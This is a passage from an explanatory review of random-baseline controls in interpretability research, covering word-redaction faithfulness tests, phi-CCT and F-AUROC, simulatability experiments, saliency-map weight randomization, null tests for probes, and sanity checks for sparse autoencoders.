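Random words would match the model's choice only if nearly five of the 13 words could each flip the label alone, which seems like a lot. In Zhou and Shah's experiment on film-review sentences, random words reached 3.4%, about an eighth of the 26.4% ceiling. The same proportion here would give a random flip rate of 4.4% and a normalized gap of 0.27.

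That estimate comes from a different model and a different kind of text, so it cannot replace a measurement. Some tweets may be so close to the boundary between the labels that almost any marker would change their label. If many are, the random rate could approach 12.4%.

The missing random flip rate should take almost no extra computation, because the researchers had already run the model with each word redacted to find the most influential one. The share of each tweet's runs in which the label changed, averaged over the tweets, is the exact rate.

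### Did training improve the choice of words?

The same study trained the models to name the most influential word. On a separate set of tweets, the flip rate for Tulu-2 7B rose from 12.0% to 30.0%. After training on the correct sentiment labels instead, the rate was only 12.6%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

Better word choice may explain much of the 18-point gain, but the trained model also has its own ceiling and random flip rate, which may account for some of it. If training made the model's answers easier to change, redacting any word would flip more labels. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's out-of-domain tests, the scores of real explanations and random words similarly rose together. Measuring the random flip rate before and after training would show how much of the gain came from choosing better words.

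The results varied between tasks. On news headlines, training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's flip rate from 24.8% to 19.9% but raised the larger model's from 18.5% to 28.1%.

When Tulu-2 7B could list any number of words, its flip rate on tweets was 21.6% before training and 45.1% after. Both figures are well above the one-word rates, but longer lists of random words would also flip more labels. The study therefore grouped the lists by length, from one word to five, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones at every length. Longer lists therefore don't explain the improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how far above chance the models were before or after training.

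In another version of the test, the model had to rewrite the tweet with one word redacted, and the study excluded rewrites that broke the instructions. This left 886 of 5,000 tweets for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model and 4,706 after training. The flip rate rose from 10.2% to 27.1%, but this result is harder to interpret because some of the rise may come from the difference between the two sets of tweets.

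### Explanations that mention everything

The length problem is worse when a model explains itself in sentences, because the explanation can mention nearly every word of the input. Siegel and colleagues measure faithfulness in a way that gives no credit for mentioning everything. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a text and run the model again in a new session. They record whether the insertion changed the predicted label and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

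An older measure, the Counterfactual Test, looks only at insertions that changed the label and counts how many of them the explanation mentions. A model that repeats the whole input in its explanation scores 100%. The phi-CCT (phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test) also uses the insertions that changed nothing. Let a and b be the numbers of label-changing insertions that the explanation does and does not mention, and let c and d be the same for insertions that left the label unchanged. Then

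phi-CCT = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

This is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is positive only if explanations mention the inserted words more often when they changed the label than when they didn't. The table shows four invented models, each tested with 1,000 insertions, of which 100 changed the label.

| Model's explanations | Label-changing words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Counterfactual Test | phi-CCT |
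|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole input | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100% | undefined (0 ÷ 0) |
| Mention a random 60% of words | 60 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 60% | 0 |
| Long and informative | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80% | 0.41 |
| Short and informative | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 50% | 0.46 |

The insertions that did not change the label serve as a random baseline. They show how often the model mentions a word regardless of its effect, so random explanations are unnecessary. If a model's mentions were unrelated to the label changes, chance alone would put its score between about −0.06 and 0.06 in 95% of experiments with 1,000 independent insertions.

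The correlation also has a weakness, because it can give a lower score to explanations that better separate label-changing words from other words. In the last two rows, the long explanations mention 80% of the label-changing words and 20% of the others, compared with 50% and 5% for the short ones. The long explanations still score lower because label-changing words are rare, so the correlation penalizes unnecessary mentions heavily. Siegel and colleagues saw this with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored higher when told to be concise. The effect was strongest on a dataset where only 1.4% of insertions changed the label.

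Their remedy is a score called F-AUROC. They ask each model for explanations of several lengths, plot the two rates of mention against each other, and measure the area under the outline of these points. The score is 0.5 for a model whose mentions carry no information and 1 for a perfect model, and it does not depend on how rare the label changes are. If the long and short explanations in the table came from the same model, its score would be 0.83.

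Across 75 models, larger models within a family generally scored higher on these measures. But the tests insert only adjectives and adverbs, and Siegel and colleagues note that a model could learn to mention just those.

Researchers could compute the same correlation for lists of words already in the text. For each word, they would record whether it is on the list and whether redacting it alone flips the label. The Tulu-2 runs for the search on tweets already include the second result for every word.

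### Does knowing the important sentence help predict the next answer?

Another kind of test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) used GPT-5-mini as the judge. It showed the judge a question about a Wikipedia passage, a model's answer, and another question about the same passage. The judge predicted the model's second answer twice, first without an explanation of the first answer and then with one. The score is the change in exact match, the share of predictions identical to the model's real answer.

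In this test, the top sentence from the attribution method MExGen added 16.9 points for Llama-3, compared with 4.5 for random sentences. Because MExGen chose the top sentence, the result does not show whether Llama-3 could have named it.

Single tokens helped little, probably because they gave the judge no new information. For example, when Llama-3's answer was *Arthur Woolf*, the most important token was *Arthur*.

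The 16.9 points may not all reflect knowledge about Llama-3. The judge's prompts do not include the passage, so every sentence also supplies facts that may help answer the next question. Random sentences control for this only if they are as informative as the attributed ones, and a sentence that answers one question may contain more facts than an average sentence. The result also depends on the judge, since the attributed sentence added only 3.9 points with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. The paper reports no random-sentence result for comparison in that case.

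The explanations Llama-3 wrote after answering, some of which were empty or incomplete, raised the judge's exact match by 3.2 points, less than random sentences did. The step-by-step reasoning it wrote before answering raised exact match by 24.0 points. But the same reasoning raised exact match by an average of 18.2 points when the judge had to predict two other models' answers, so most of the gain came from information about the passage and the task rather than about Llama-3.

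Another model's explanation is a stricter control than random text, because it is equally fluent and usually mentions sensible evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues used this control in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models read short descriptions, made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained each judgment in sentences. Five other models then predicted each model's judgment on a case that differed from the original in at most two features.

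The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. So the explanations contained some information specific to the model that wrote them. But they were far from reliable, since 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

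These explanations were written in sentences, so the result does not show that newer models can list the words their answers depend on. Researchers could apply the same control to lists by redacting the words that another model names for the same text and label, matching the number of markers. A list that beats random words but not the other model's list may reflect only a general sense of which words matter in such texts.

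## What do random controls show about explanations of a model's internals?

Random controls show that explanations of a model's internals can look convincing and score well even when the model or part of the explanation is random. The tests in earlier sections randomized the selected words. Researchers who study a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) can randomize other things, and each choice tests a different claim.

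| What researchers randomize | What they keep | Claim the control tests |
|---|---|---|
| The selected words or pixels | The trained model | The method selects better than chance |
| The model's weights | The architecture, the inputs and the explanation method | The explanation depends on what the model learned |
| The internal features offered as an explanation | The trained model and its activations | The explanation scores well because its features were learned |

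An explanation method can pass one of these controls and fail another. For example, a method that always highlights the adjectives in a review will beat random words on most sentiment classifiers, but it will highlight the same adjectives after someone scrambles the classifier's weights.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which give every pixel in an image an importance score. They computed a map for a trained image classifier, replaced the network's weights with random numbers and computed the map again. The weights hold everything the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient changes when the weights change.

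The main version of the test randomized one more layer at each step, starting from the output, until the whole network was random. This changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which locates important regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it passes back through the network, gave nearly the same maps throughout.

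Integrated Gradients and InputXGrad had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed scores, whose signs show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the black, zero-valued background of a handwritten digit gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. The digit therefore stays visible even when the signs are random.

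A second test shuffles the training labels, so a network can only memorize them. If a method gives the same explanation for a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses as for one trained with the real diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to over 95% accuracy on shuffled labels and compared the networks' saliency maps with those of normally trained networks. The Gradients and GradCAM maps changed again, while Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

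Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that people naturally notice edges, so these maps look right whether or not they reflect the model. They see saliency maps as a case of visual appeal replacing a clear null hypothesis.

### Why random noise passes

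Passing the weight test does not show that a method is faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, a common measure of how much a map changes. The index depends on the covariance between the maps before and after the change, which is zero on average for unrelated noise. A method that returned new random noise for each network would therefore get nearly the best possible result. Plain gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which may explain part of their success on the test. Running a method twice on the same network would reveal noise generated afresh each time, but not the noise in gradients, which is the same on every run.

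Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should not change completely when only the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so the lake should score near zero before and after randomization. Strong activations tend to remain influential too. With random weights, a group of activations has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from a group of the same size that is at least ten times as strong. In a ResNet-34 image classifier, randomizing one late layer barely changed the outputs, because skip connections carry the signal around that layer.

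Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and the argument about intact lower layers does not apply in that case. Yet the method clearly outperformed plain gradients, InputXGrad and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scored patches of each image and measured how far the prediction fell. One possible reason is that blurring does the most damage to patches with strong edges, which Guided Backpropagation highlights. Running the same test on an edge detector's map would show how much of this success edges alone can produce.

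Binder and colleagues rightly recommend using weight randomization only to test whether an explanation changes at all. A method whose maps never change when the weights are randomized cannot be used to study what a model learned, but a larger change does not mean a more faithful explanation.

### Explaining a dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

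Correcting for multiple tests removes the simplest cases, but it doesn't help when an effect is much larger than guessing would produce and yet no larger than in a random network. For those cases, the paper recommends running the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. Their scores form the null distribution, and the trained network's p-value comes from its rank among them, just as an explanation's p-value in *ICE* comes from its rank among random word sets.

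The paper applied this test to probes, simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. It compared each trained network with 100 randomized ones.

| Property the probe reads | Network | Layers that beat guessing | Layers that beat randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | None |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | All | Middle layers only |
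| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | All | Final layers |

Random networks do well here because random weights still give every word its own vector. A probe can learn from labeled reviews that the vector for *superb* goes with positive reviews, even though the network has learned nothing. The null results for BERT therefore mean only that the test did not detect any improvement from training over a random network. BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar.

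The choice of null determines what a significant result means. In the Pythia test, the randomized networks kept their trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. A probe on these embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The test therefore measures whether the trained layers add anything to the embeddings. Randomizing the embeddings too would make the model's advantage over the random networks include information already in its trained embeddings.

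Other nulls can be too easy or impossible to beat. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the activations are related to the property at all, and they can be related even in a random network. Rotating the activations mixes the neurons but keeps all the information, so a linear probe would have essentially the same accuracy after any rotation. Every null score would then tie with the real one, and the p-value would be 1 however much the model had learned. The same rotation would be a sensible null for a claim about individual neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks researchers to report which null they used.

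The paper calls beating random networks a low bar because several incompatible explanations may pass the test. In its example, a model copies an input of 0 or 1 to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off just one node leaves every output unchanged, so an explanation based on A alone and one based on B alone both match the model. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 distinguishes them, because the model then outputs 1 while the explanation based on B alone predicts 0.

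### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, the tools in Chanin's benchmark tests, are meant to get around this by rewriting a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The encoder sets the strengths z, most of which are zero, and the decoder stores the features' directions d. A typical autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B represents 2,304 numbers using about 160 of its 73,728 features at a time.

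Researchers often use automated interpretation, or AutoInterp, to measure whether people can understand these features. A language model describes a feature from texts that strongly activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts activate it, a task where guessing is right half the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study, found that learned features consistently outscored the baselines on a similar measure, even when the test used randomly chosen text fragments.

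Tests on language models with random weights cast doubt on what automated interpretability scores mean. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. The version presented at ICLR 2026, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings". According to a second-hand account in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated scoring.

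Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random directions, which can move only slightly. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means no change.
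- The Frozen Encoder has random weights that determine which texts activate each feature. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

The best baseline on each measure came close to the trained autoencoder. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on AutoInterp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing predicts a concept, such as sentiment, from the single most relevant feature. Causal editing transfers feature values from one word to another, for example from *Tokyo* to *Paris*. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The causal editing score averages success at changing the targeted fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

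No single baseline did this well on every measure. The table shows results for one autoencoder design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
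| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An edit that changed nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the first task and succeed completely at the second. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is thus only about a quarter of the way from no edit to the trained autoencoder's 0.72. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close there because editing hardly worked for any autoencoder.

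The two decoder baselines are also only partly random, because their encoders are trained. AutoInterp and sparse probing depend only on when features activate, which the encoder determines. The Frozen Encoder baseline, whose activation patterns are random, did considerably worse on AutoInterp. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder can also learn a lot about directions. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature, but a direction may not need to be that close to be useful. Raising the minimum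 similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and freezing the directions completely lowered it to about 0.56.

With three seeds, trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, so the claim that the baselines "match" them is too strong. The lack of a significant difference in the other 19 comparisons does not show that the two are equal, and the AutoInterp scores come from single runs. Still, a sparse probing score of 0.70 is little evidence in favor of a new autoencoder if one with random directions scores 0.69.

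### Weak features or weak measures?

These results could mean either that trained autoencoders learn poor features or that the measures are too easy to do well on, in which case the features may be good. Tests on real activations cannot settle which is true, because nobody knows the model's true features.

Korznikov and colleagues therefore also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of total and active features. They counted a true feature as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The closest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.34, so chance cannot explain a recovery.

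When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, largely the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered three of the 3,200.

This test supports both readings. Three designs learned poor features, even under favorable conditions. Explained variance is also a weak measure, because a design that recovered 43% of the features scored the same as designs that recovered less than 10%. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real networks, so the percentages may not apply to language models. TopK's advantage did not clearly hold there either, since partly random versions of it stayed competitive on Gemma.

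Korznikov and colleagues present their study as a critique of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". For real language models, the evidence favors this narrower conclusion about the measures. Chanin's finding that most benchmark scores could not reliably separate autoencoder designs also supports it. The results on random transformers suggest, as did the forum thread, that some features may describe patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. No one seems to have independently replicated the frozen baselines yet.

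Researchers still use AutoInterp scores as evidence that a network is interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for neurons in a network where only a few are active at a time. An ordinary network of the same width scored 0.667, and guessing would score 0.500. These comparisons support the claim that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. Testing the same sparse network with random weights would show how much of the 0.866 depends on what the network learned.
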